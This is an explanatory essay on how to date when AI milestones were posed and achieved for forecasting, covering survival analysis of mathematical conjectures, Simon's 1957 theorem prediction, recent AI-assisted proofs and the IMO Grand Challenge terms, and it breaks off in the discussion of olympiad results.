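# Dating when an AI milestone was posed and when it was achieved

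## What has to be dated, and why the dates are hard to fix

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have set public goals for their machines, such as beating the world chess champion, naming the object in a photograph, and doing any mental work that a person can do. Machines have reached some of these goals but not others. To estimate how long a remaining goal may take, forecasters sometimes count the years it took to reach goals that have been met.

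Every such count needs two dates. The posing date is when a milestone, a stated capability that an AI system either has or lacks, counts as set. The achievement date is when it counts as met. The years between them are the milestone's duration. Enough durations from similar cases give a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something happened in past cases that a forecaster judges similar to the new one. If half of thirty comparable milestones were met within twenty years, a fair first guess, before looking at the details of a new one, is that it has a 50% chance of being met within twenty years.

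Unmet goals have no end date. A goal posed in 1990 and still open in 2020 has lasted at least thirty years, but its full duration is unknown. Statisticians call such a case censored. Dropping the censored cases leaves only the goals that were achieved, and the quick ones are over-represented among those. A forecast that *New Scientist* ran in December 2010 drew this complaint. Arbesman and Courtland had taken the times that mathematicians needed to solve 18 problems and inferred roughly even odds that someone would settle "P versus NP" by 2024. (That problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.) *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) recounts the dispute that followed, in which one reader objected that the method "looked only at problems that actually were solved".

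### Conjectures, where the dates look easy

Mathematics ought to be the easiest field in which to date problems and their solutions, because a conjecture is a precise statement, usually with an author and a year, and a proof either settles it or doesn't. In 2014 AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence bearing on the future of AI, gathered conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. In 2020 the group checked the list again and recorded what had changed. Bergal (2020) explains in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that, so far as open theoretical problems in AI resemble problems in mathematics, the time taken to resolve conjectures is a starting point for estimating how long the AI problems will take.

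To use the open conjectures as well as the solved ones, the group drew a Kaplan–Meier curve. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the method in 1958, and most of its users are medical statisticians, who face the same difficulty with patients still alive when a study ends. The curve estimates the share of conjectures still open a given number of years after they were posed. It starts at 1 and drops only when a conjecture closes. At each drop, the analyst multiplies the curve's previous value by the fraction of conjectures still under observation that stayed open.

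Take four invented conjectures. A fell after 10 years and C after 30. B is still open at 20 years and D at 40.

| Years since posing | What happens | Cases under observation just before | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A solved | 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 20 | B drops out, unsolved | 3 | 0.75 |
| 30 | C solved | 2 | 0.75 × 1/2 = 0.375 |
| 40 | D drops out, unsolved | 1 | 0.375 |

The curve passes one half at 30 years, whereas the average of the two solved cases alone is 20. B has no end date, but it still counts among the four cases at year 10, which is how the method uses information from unfinished cases. The result also depends on the dates. If a historian decided that C was really posed fifteen years after the recorded date, C's duration would become 15 years, and the curve would reach one half at 15 years instead of 30.

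Bergal found that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years closely fits the data for the real conjectures. On that curve, half the conjectures are still open 117 years after they were posed, and a quarter after 234. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* that an exponential curve implies a constant hazard, which is the rate at which still-open cases close. Here the hazard is about 0.6% a year, or 6% a decade, whether a conjecture was posed last week or two centuries ago.

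The far end of the curve is poorly supported because very few conjectures have been around that long. A Kaplan–Meier curve reaches zero only if the longest-running case ended in a solution, and here that case was solved at 750 years. Zero has no logarithm, so the spreadsheet's fitting function could not use that point. Bergal left it out and judged from the graph that it agreed with the fit reasonably well. That judgement is fair, since the fitted curve leaves about 1% of conjectures open at 750 years. Clark and colleagues suggest cutting such plots short where few cases remain.

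Bergal worries more about which conjectures get onto Wikipedia's list, since it records the ones that people remember. An old conjecture may be more likely to be remembered if someone solved it, which would make the half-life too short. Conjectures that were especially hard may be the ones that became famous, which would make it too long. Recently solved conjectures probably get extra attention too, and that matters because the rate at which mathematicians pose conjectures has changed. Hisano and Sornette, who built their own data set from the list, suspect that the half-life is too long because the list is missing many conjectures that were solved within a few years or decades. Nobody has measured the net effect of these distortions.

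Hisano and Sornette's study is the nearest thing to a replication of Bergal's, but the two agree less closely than they seem to. Hisano and Sornette started from about 160 conjectures and looked for the original source of both dates. For 16 of them, they could not establish one date or the other. Of the remaining 144, 60 had answers by January 2012. In their simplest adequate model, open conjectures are resolved at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a mean wait of 100 years. Bergal's summary also gives a figure of about 100 years, but as a half-life. An exponential with a mean of 100 years has a half-life of 69, against her 117. Hisano and Sornette also fitted their model only to waits longer than twenty years and allowed for a growing stream of new conjectures, so uncertain dates explain at most part of the gap.

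Both fits assume a constant rate. A Kaplan–Meier curve relies on a similar assumption. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, list among its assumptions that early and late entrants face the same odds and that the analyst knows exactly when each event happened. Hisano and Sornette doubted that the first assumption holds in mathematics, because the number of mathematicians has grown so much, and concluded that the data were too few and too unsteady to reveal the true distribution. There is more reason for that doubt now. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial maps that had been open since 1939. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that on August 1 OpenAI credited an unreleased model with ten further advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős, and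 that many mathematicians see a phase transition. These results don't establish a new rate, but the 117-year figure describes how long conjectures took to resolve up to 2020, and it would be rash to assume it still applies.

### One conjecture, several dates

The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the familiar cannonball pile, which fills about 74% of it. The usual dates are 1611 for when it was posed and 1998 for when it was proved, 387 years later. Both dates are defensible, though there are other candidates.

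Kepler's 1611 booklet on the six-cornered snowflake claims that the cannonball packing is the "tightest possible" (Hales, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, 2024). The idea may be older, because Kepler had been corresponding with Thomas Harriot, who had worked on stacked cannonballs for Sir Walter Raleigh. This cannot be checked, since Harriot's work on packings is unpublished and largely undated (Hales, *A Computer Verification of the Kepler Conjecture*) and his known letters to Kepler do not deal directly with sphere packing (*Configuration Spaces of Equal Spheres Touching a Given Sphere*, 2016). The earliest known statement therefore dates from 1611, but Kepler made it only in passing. David Hilbert made it a problem for the profession when he put it on his list of open questions in 1900, and László Fejes Tóth worked out the first detailed strategy for a proof in 1953. Either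 year could be taken as the date when mathematicians took up the problem in earnest.

As for when the Kepler conjecture was proved, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. It relied on long computer calculations, and a panel of twelve referees worked on it for years until, by Hales's account, they were exhausted and quit. The *Annals of Mathematics* printed the main article in 2005. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) records that the full proof appeared in 2006 without complete certification from the referees. Hales had meanwhile launched Flyspeck, a project to have software check every logical step, which lists August 10, 2014 as its completion date.

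Hales and colleagues say that the 1998 work established the truth of the Kepler conjecture, and later events support them, but this was harder to judge at the time. Wu-Yi Hsiang had also claimed a proof around 1990, and the field rejected it only after a heated debate, which included counterexamples that Hales published in 1994. Anyone who dated the achievement by the first announcement would for a while have had the wrong person and year. The 2014 date is also complicated, because Flyspeck checked a reworked proof, correcting hundreds of small errors along the way, and so did not certify the original.

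Stopping the clock in 1998 or in 2014 makes a difference of sixteen years, which hardly shows on a duration of four centuries. Starting it in 1611 or in 1953 makes a difference of 342. Between them these choices put the duration anywhere from 45 years to 403. (Checking need not take so long: mathematicians had verified the Jacobian result by the morning after its announcement, according to Fortune.)

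### Why AI goals are harder

Kepler's conjecture kept its meaning for four hundred years. The Flyspeck team restated it as a bound on the number of ball centres inside a large container, with no mention of density, and a proof of the new statement also proves the original. AI goals rarely keep their meaning in this way, because people state them loosely and a later, more exact wording may describe a different achievement.

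Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the largest example. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, forecasts when AGI will arrive, partly from the record of past technologies. It defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost, and it traces the goal back to the field's founding at Dartmouth in 1956. The cost condition is part of the modern definition, and whether the people at Dartmouth had set this goal or only a vaguer version of it is a matter of interpretation. A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the same forecasting method, raised the related objection that there is no clear-cut "first trial" from which to count, and that a system may have AGI to some degree instead of simply having it or not.

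In image recognition, the goal changed as researchers worked on it. The best-known test is ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into categories. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, AI Impacts says it does not know when anyone built the first successful image classifier. It mentions LeNet, a pioneering network from 1998, and Pascal VOC, a contest that ran from 2005. The ImageNet contest itself began in 2010. The end date is also uncertain because it depends on the human benchmark used. A program called AlexNet beat the group's benchmark for a human beginner in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3%, and in 2015 another program reached 4.5%, slightly better than the benchmark for a strong human. Depending on the dates chosen, the interval is as short as two years, from the first ImageNet contest to AlexNet, or as long as 17, from LeNet to the 2015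 program.

The board game Go has much clearer rules and a ranking system, but its milestones are hard to date because machines improved gradually. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts beginner-level play no more than 19 years after the first attempt, and superhuman play in 2017, more than thirty years later. "Playing Go" therefore took either at most 19 years or about half a century, depending on which level counts. The first figure is an upper bound because the group knows that programs had reached beginner level by 1987, but not when they first did. Statisticians call this left censoring, which means that an event is known only to have happened before a certain date.

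A forecaster cannot wait for historians to settle all this, and needs a rule for each end of the clock. For the posing date there are three serious candidates:

- First statement: the clock starts when someone first states the goal in public, whether or not anybody works on it.
- First serious attempt: it starts when people first put real effort into building a system that would do the task.
- First agreed test: it starts when the field settles on a fixed test that would show whether a system had succeeded.

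For the achievement date there are also three:

- First demonstration: the clock stops on the first public occasion when a system did the task at least once.
- Benchmark parity: it stops when a system's score on a fixed test equals the score of a chosen group of people.
- Dependable use: it stops when the system does the task reliably, in ordinary conditions, for people who rely on it.

Any rule from the first list can be paired with any rule from the second, so one goal can have up to nine durations. Only a few goals, including chess, have records good enough to fill in most of them. Some pairs make little sense. If an analyst uses the first ImageNet contest as the posing date for image recognition and LeNet as the first demonstration, the goal appears to have been achieved twelve years before it was posed.

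## Counting from the first statement of the goal

The main advantage of the first-statement rule is that other people can check the date. Two analysts who disagree can read the dated statement, whereas they could argue indefinitely about when work on a problem became serious. The rule also counts the years when researchers thought the goal hopeless or were busy with something else. Forecasters often need those years. Someone who asks how long a newly stated goal will take doesn't yet know whether anybody will work on it, so the fair comparison is with past goals timed from their own first statements.

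A prediction from 1957 is a good test of the rule. On November 14 of that year, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, spoke at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with Allen Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). In it, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints. One concerned chess, and another was that "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".

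This posing date is clearer than most in AI. Named authors stated the goal in a single sentence on an exact day, and counting from its publication instead of from the banquet changes the duration by only a year. Identifying the event that matches the sentence is harder.

### What the sentence requires

"Discover" is the hardest word to interpret. Elsewhere in the talk, Simon described a program, the Logic Theorist, that could "discover proofs for mathematical theorems", and he stressed that this was different from verifying proofs, which a simple procedure could do. The Logic Theorist started from a theorem that people had supplied and searched for a proof by trial and error, using rules of thumb such as preferring steps that brought it closer to its goal. If "discover" means the same thing in the prediction, a machine that proves somebody else's conjecture would meet this requirement. But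 the prediction's wording is "discover and prove", and on a stricter reading the machine must also come up with the statement.

The mathematician Richard Bellman soon wrote to the journal to complain about the predictions. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell sum up his view of them as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Bellman also objected that the talk applied "think", "learn" and "create" to machines without defining them. Simon and Newell answered that they used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans", as quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. The exchange didn't cover "discover", but the same standard favours the looser reading, since people readily call it a discovery when a mathematician settles a conjecture that someone else posed.

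It also suggests asking, as a rough test, whether mathematicians would have named the machine as an author if it had been a person. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Newell and Simon did list the Logic Theorist as co-author of a paper, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected.

The talk did not specify who would judge whether a theorem was important or whether it had been proved. A theorem can be new and difficult without mattering much to other mathematicians, and confirming a proof can take years, as it did for Hales's.

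### Candidates for the achievement date

The table gives five events that an analyst might accept, with durations in calendar years from 1957.

| Event | Year | Duration | The machine's part | The people's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | 19 | Worked through a huge list of cases | Devised the strategy that produced the list |
| Robbins conjecture | 1996 | 39 | Found the proof by search | Posed the question and wrote the search program |
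| Convergence of Nesterov's method | 2025 | 68 | Suggested steps, many of them wrong | Checked each answer and fed back the correct parts |
| Unit distance conjecture | 2026 | 69 | Produced the whole argument | Posed the question and polished the write-up |
| Riemann hypothesis | 2026 | 69 | Supplied key steps | Posed the question and chose the approach |

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to a finite number of cases, which a computer checked. The theorem is famous and the proof needed the computer, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) observes that in such work the computer proposed no new ideas and only calculated faster than people could. The proof also started a long debate about whether an argument that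 no human can check in full is a proof. Nobody lists the computer as an author. The 19-year duration therefore stands only if "a digital computer will prove" means that a proof will require a digital computer, which is a strained reading.

The Robbins conjecture is a much better match. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins, at Harvard, asked whether a particular short set of axioms was enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1996 William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that it was. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, graded the 1957 predictions for an internet mailing list and could think of no closer match for the theorem prediction. He added that the program had proved the theorem but not discovered it.

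That objection is less damaging than it looks, because it would exclude all five events in the table. The Robbins proof is weaker on importance. The case for it in the press release that Sullivan quotes rests on the problem's age and the great mathematicians who had worked on it, but a problem can be old and hard even if little depends on its answer.

When the philosopher William Rapaport emailed Simon in September 1998 to ask for a citation, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He would hardly have written that if he thought the theorem prediction was still unmet after forty years, so perhaps he accepted one of the two older dates. It is equally possible that he was judging the four predictions as a group, or their direction rather than their timing.

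### The proofs of 2025 and 2026

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, began to contribute to open problems in 2025. That October, Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to work on a 1983 question about Yurii Nesterov's method for finding the lowest point of a function. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, he spent about twelve hours over three days separating correct steps from false ones before he had a proof of a simplified version, and a few more days on the full result. He considered the result good enough for a top optimization journal, though he did not think the problem was the most important one. Ryu did all the checking during the search, so this was a collaboration, and it is hard to defend a count of 68 years, ending in 2025, as the time it took for a computer to prove something.

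A claimed milestone can also turn out not to be new. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, posted what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first solution by a language model, working on its own, to an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in a 1977 paper. By January 4 the pair had a solution to a different Erdős problem, and nobody found an earlier solution to that one. Quanta Magazine reports that they used Aristotle, an AI tool from the company Harmonic, to certify the logic. An analyst who accepted the first announcement would have dated the milestone only ten days too early, but would have credited the model with solving a problem that had been solved nearly half a century before.

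The strongest candidate came on May 20, 2026, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives *n* raised to a power slightly above 1, and that power falls towards 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The model found arrangements, for arbitrarily large *n*, with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs for some fixed ε greater than zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This is tiny, but it doesn't shrink as *n* grows, so the conjecture is false.

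Nine mathematicians signed that paper, which contains a complete proof, simplified from the model's and checked by people. The model produced the original proof in one attempt, and people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, another OpenAI system. The result fits the 1957 sentence better than anything before it, for two reasons. First, most experts had probably believed the conjecture, so disproving it was closer to discovering a theorem than proving it would have been. Second, a competent judge considered the result important: Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended acceptance by the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", and that no earlier proof by an AI had come close.

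Later announcements concerned more famous problems, but outsiders have checked them unevenly. On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the equations can sometimes "blow up", and noted that the result was controversial. OpenAI had also supplied a version in Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step. A month later a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean version did not match the written paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different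 proofs. On October 26 OpenAI also announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147 pages private while five physicists review them, so the result can't yet be used to date a milestone.

On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's model, and published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library certified it. They explain the check in four parts:

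- Experts had already vetted the library's own statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the library's statement.
- Several proof checkers, some of them written by outsiders, accepted the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also published a record of his checks, in which he found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the formal statement matched the real problem. The communities' third check addresses that point, so their account is the better guide.

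The proof therefore looks sound, but it is less clear who should get credit for it. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his note, in which he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* also reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier. They are still working through it.

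The Clay Institute applies a slower rule than the Lean community. Unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on November 22. The institute will consider a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two more years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. An analyst who waited until then would get a duration of at least 71 years.

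Of these, the unit distance result of May 2026 best fits the 1957 prediction as most readers would understand it, which gives a duration of 69 years. Simon and Newell never explained what they meant by "important", and an analyst who ignores the word should choose the Robbins proof instead, which gives 39 years.

If "discover" strictly means that the machine must both propose and prove a major theorem, the goal could still be called unmet. It would then be a censored case, open for at least 69 years. By 1975 the program Automated Mathematician had proposed the theorem that every whole number factors into primes in only one way, but mathematicians had long known it. In October 2025 several mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to look for large values of a quantity in the study of permutations. The code it wrote led them to a geometric structure that nobody had asked about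 or noticed in fifty years, though people had to recognise it. In some other cases, according to Quanta Magazine, programs have formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with very little help, but as of early 2026 none of those results was a major breakthrough.

### Three objections to the rule

Someone can nearly always find an earlier statement of the goal. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that mathematicians have long considered automating proofs, so a 1957 talk by two computer scientists is unlikely to be the first mention of the idea. Within AI, John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote a proposal in 1955 for a workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. Its broad aim was to get machines to simulate intelligence, which surely includes proving theorems. Counting from that proposal adds two years to every duration in the table.

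The two-year difference hardly matters, but the rule for choosing a first statement does, because a statement as broad as the Dartmouth proposal contains almost every goal the field has pursued since. If analysts used it for all of them, each duration would be the achievement year minus 1955, and the posing dates would give a forecaster no information. The 1957 talk has the same problem, since Simon also said in it that the problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". A sensible repair is to accept only a statement specific enough that a reader could tell when a later system had failed to meet it. The theorem prediction barely passes this test, and the Dartmouth proposal does not.

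Even a specific milestone can leave a choice of starting dates. Suppose the milestone is an AI system proving the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann stated the problem in 1859, which gives 167 years, but he set it for people. Understanding AI notes that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagined an AI with this task, and counting from there gives 12 years. Bostrom was describing a hypothetical danger, not setting a goal. There may well be an earlier mention, so 12 years is a minimum.

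The second objection is that analysts choose the statement with hindsight. They remember the 1957 talk because it was bold and its authors became famous, and they treat its predictions unequally. Besides the chess and theorem predictions, the talk predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of qualitative statements about programs. Sullivan had candidates for chess and the theorem, but left the music to other members of the list and found the psychology prediction difficult to assess. A historian who collects milestones will also tend to keep the ones with a satisfying end date. The goals that drop out are disproportionately vague or unmet, so censored cases are lost before anyone calculates a base rate. The first-statement rule can't prevent this by itself.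 It would help to start from a complete list written before the results were known and to score every item on it.

Lastly, the author may have meant something different from what the wording says. Simon and Newell contrasted their "heuristic" approach, which imitates how people solve problems with rules of thumb, with procedures that reach an answer mechanically. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* classes EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture as exhaustive symbolic search. If Simon and Newell had in mind a machine that reasons as a mathematician does, the proof satisfied the wording of their prediction by a method that they were trying to leave behind. But the prediction doesn't specify a method, and an analyst who adds conditions from the rest of the talk starts to change the goal. It is safer to go by the wording, as long as the analyst acknowledges that the goal being dated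 may differ slightly from the one Simon and Newell had in mind.

### How far back to look

Two American studies from the 1960s show how much can depend on how far back a historian looks. Both asked where useful innovations had come from and broke each innovation's history into dated research "events". The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight examined 20 weapon systems and other military equipment, and counted only events from the twenty years before each development. It classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only two events, 0.3% of the total, came from basic research, meaning research with no application in view.

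The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's basic research, backed a study called TRACES. It examined innovations such as the contraceptive pill and the video tape recorder, tracing some of their histories back to the 1850s. About 70% of the events it traced were "non-mission" research, its closest category to basic research. These events were most frequent twenty to thirty years before the innovation, mostly earlier than the period Hindsight covered.

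TRACES's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the window matters. Twenty years before the innovation, 70% of its non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38% of its mission-oriented ones. Out of every 100 events, 70 are non-mission, and a twenty-year window keeps 21 of them. It keeps between 19 and 30 of the other 30, assuming development work came no earlier than mission-oriented research. The non-mission share therefore falls from 70% to between 41% and 53%.

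The window alone makes a large difference, but the result is still far from 0.3%, so most of the disagreement must come from elsewhere. The studies chose different kinds of innovation and sorted research events into different categories, and their sponsors had opposite interests in the answer. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using very unscientific studies to discredit the Defense Department's results in advance, and the innovations in TRACES do look like ones chosen because science led to them. Both studies dated contributions rather than goals, so the parallel with AI milestones is loose. But an analyst looking for the first statement of a goal must also choose which cases to include and how far back to search, and should make both choices before seeing the resulting durations.

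## Counting from the first serious attempt or the first agreed test

A goal can stay open for decades because it is hard, or because nobody is working on it. The first-statement rule doesn't distinguish between these cases. Counting from the first serious attempt leaves out the years when nobody tried, because they are poor evidence of difficulty. Open Philanthropy's AGI forecast counts from 1956 for a similar reason.

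This rule usually, but not always, gives a shorter duration. The Logic Theorist was already searching for proofs when Simon made his theorem prediction, so an analyst who accepts that program as a serious attempt has to start counting slightly before the prediction.

### Splitting the duration at beginner level

AI Impacts applied the rule in a series of pages from October 2020. Each dates the first program to attempt a task, the first to match a human beginner, and the first to match or beat the best people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first two in 1957, because the first complete chess program seems to have played at about beginner strength. It puts the third in 2006, when a machine's rating first passed the highest human rating. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) and Korzekwa (2020),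 on the video game StarCraft, take the same approach. The table adds the group's dates for Go and for sorting photographs.

| Task | First attempt | Beginner level | Best-human level | Years from attempt to beginner | Years from beginner to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 2006 | about 0 | about 49 |
| Draughts | 1951 | before 1961 | 1994 | under 10 | over 33 |
| Go | 1968 | before 1987 | 2017 | under 19 | over 30 |
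| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998 | 2018 | about 0 | about 20 |
| Sorting photographs | before 1998 | 2012 | 2015 | over 14 | 3 |

The split at beginner level comes from an older argument about how suddenly AI might overtake people. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes the view that people occupy a very narrow range of mental ability, and credits it to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others. If so, a machine that matched an ordinary person would soon match Einstein. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, tested this against games and found that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, and backgammon programs about two. Grace could not have tested the view with the total time from first attempt to champion, because that also includes the time spent getting a program to play at all.

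The starting level matters as much as the starting year. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) points out that Go programs took twenty years to go from losing to children, despite a heavy head start, to beating the best player in the world. Going from never having won a game against a professional to beating the best player took six months.

The split lets a forecaster use only the stages that apply to a new goal. If machines already do a task as well as a novice, only the last column is relevant. If nobody has built anything yet, both columns are relevant, plus the time before somebody tries. Board games had a short first stage and a long second one, while the reverse was true for sorting photographs. With only five tasks, four of them games, the table can't show which pattern is normal.

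The beginner dates are the weakest part. For StarCraft, Korzekwa had no detailed knowledge of early programs that played without hidden information. He relied on private conversations with people who write such programs. They thought a bot that could beat a new player had been possible since the game came out, so 1998 is the year an attempt could have succeeded, and the first attempt may have come later. For chess, the group took its 1957 rating from a diagram whose sources it couldn't find. Another chart, also unsourced, shows a machine above beginner strength around 1950, seven years before the supposed first complete program.

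"Beginner" is also hard to define outside games. For photographs, the group asked five people to label the images and used their median error rate of 19% as the benchmark. AlexNet beat it with an error rate of 15.3%, but would have fallen short if the group had used the best of the five, who got 11% wrong. Automated screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, had no beginner stage to time. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that automated systems started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it.

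### Which attempt was serious?

*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that borrowed the AI Impacts template, dates the first attempt at classifying ImageNet photographs to 2010, which gives three years to beginner level. AI Impacts dates the first attempt to before 1998, which gives over fourteen years. The two differ even though Korzekwa, who wrote the AI Impacts page, also advised the independent project. The earlier date reflects LeNet, which was an attempt to classify images, while 2010 is when the ImageNet contest first provided a common test. The shorter figure therefore belongs under the agreed-test rule.

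The same project calls ORAC, by the poker player Michael Caro, the first serious attempt at a poker program. ORAC reportedly beat professional-level opponents in private tests in 1983, then mostly lost to champions at the 1984 World Series of Poker. Nobody officially documented its play. If the private results were sound, the first serious attempt was far beyond beginner level. The project still counts 14 years from ORAC to Loki, a 1997 program that played better than the average person, and 18 more to a 2015 program that solved one form of the game.

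Text summarisation is a harder case because the task changed. IBM's 1958 program used word counts to score sentences and copied out the highest-scoring ones. Google's PEGASUS, the 2019 system that the project credits with average human performance, wrote new sentences. By the project's dates, the milestone took over 61 years to achieve. An analyst who regards copying and writing as separate tasks would start counting much later for writing.

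The rule is still worth keeping despite these disagreements, but an analyst should state in advance what counts as an attempt. A workable condition is that somebody built a system, ran it on the task itself and recorded how it did. ORAC barely meets this condition, and the 1998 StarCraft date does not meet it.

### A test that a stranger could apply

The agreed-test rule avoids having to decide which attempts were serious, but it needs a prize, contest or benchmark that defines success clearly enough for a stranger to judge. The IMO Grand Challenge is a good test of the rule because its organisers published unusually exact terms and several AI companies have since claimed results that sound like success.

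The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. According to the IMO, about half the contestants get medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore wins gold, and the score needed for gold changes from year to year.

By September 7, 2019, researchers had challenged the field to build an AI that could win gold. On that day Commelin (2019), in *F2F*, a thread on the chat forum of the Lean community, quoted the challenge's website. At that point the stated purpose of its central rule, which requires formal proofs, was to do away with human judges. The IMO Grand Challenge page sets out these terms:

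- The AI receives each problem as a formal statement in Lean and must return a proof in Lean.
- Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, must be able to check each one within ten minutes, which is about the time a human judge needs for a student's solution.
- A proof earns full marks or nothing.
- The AI has 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, as the students do, with no other limit on computing power.
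- The AI must be open source, public before the first day of the contest and easy for others to reproduce, and it can't use the internet.

The organisers labelled all of this "only a preliminary proposal", and it never became much more. Rute (2021) had expected detailed rules and sample problems, but decided after eighteen months that the heart of the challenge was the question of whether a computer could win gold. Myers (2022), writing in November, was still discussing what the rules should include once somebody established them.

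Among other things, he wanted a convention for writing the formal statements, and his reasons show why an outsider could not yet have judged the test. A popular benchmark labelled one of its problems as an IMO problem when it came only from the shortlist of candidates, so a claim to have solved a certain number of "IMO problems" could mean less than it seemed to. Also, when a problem asks contestants to determine something, a formal statement that includes the answer leaves the AI only to prove it. Five of the six problems in 2025 were of this kind, as Myers (2025) noted in *IMO 2025 problem statements* when he posted his own unofficial Lean versions.

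### The olympiad results

The table lists the main results and compares each with the 2019 terms.

| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Who marked it | How it compares with the 2019 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28, silver level | Mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, for DeepMind | Below gold, over the time limit on some problems, not open source |
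| 2025 | A version of DeepMind's Gemini | 35, gold level | The IMO's own graders | No Lean, not open source |
| 2025 | An experimental OpenAI model | 35, gold level | Three former IMO medallists, for OpenAI | No Lean, not open source |
| 2026 | Several AI systems | 42 | Not stated | Not known |

The 2024 result came closest in method, since AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean after people had translated the problems. However, some problems took up to three days, and a separate program handled geometry. The two programs solved four problems completely and scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold threshold. A student could have earned the missing point through partial credit, but the Grand Challenge gives none, so the programs would have needed to solve a fifth problem, for a score of 35.

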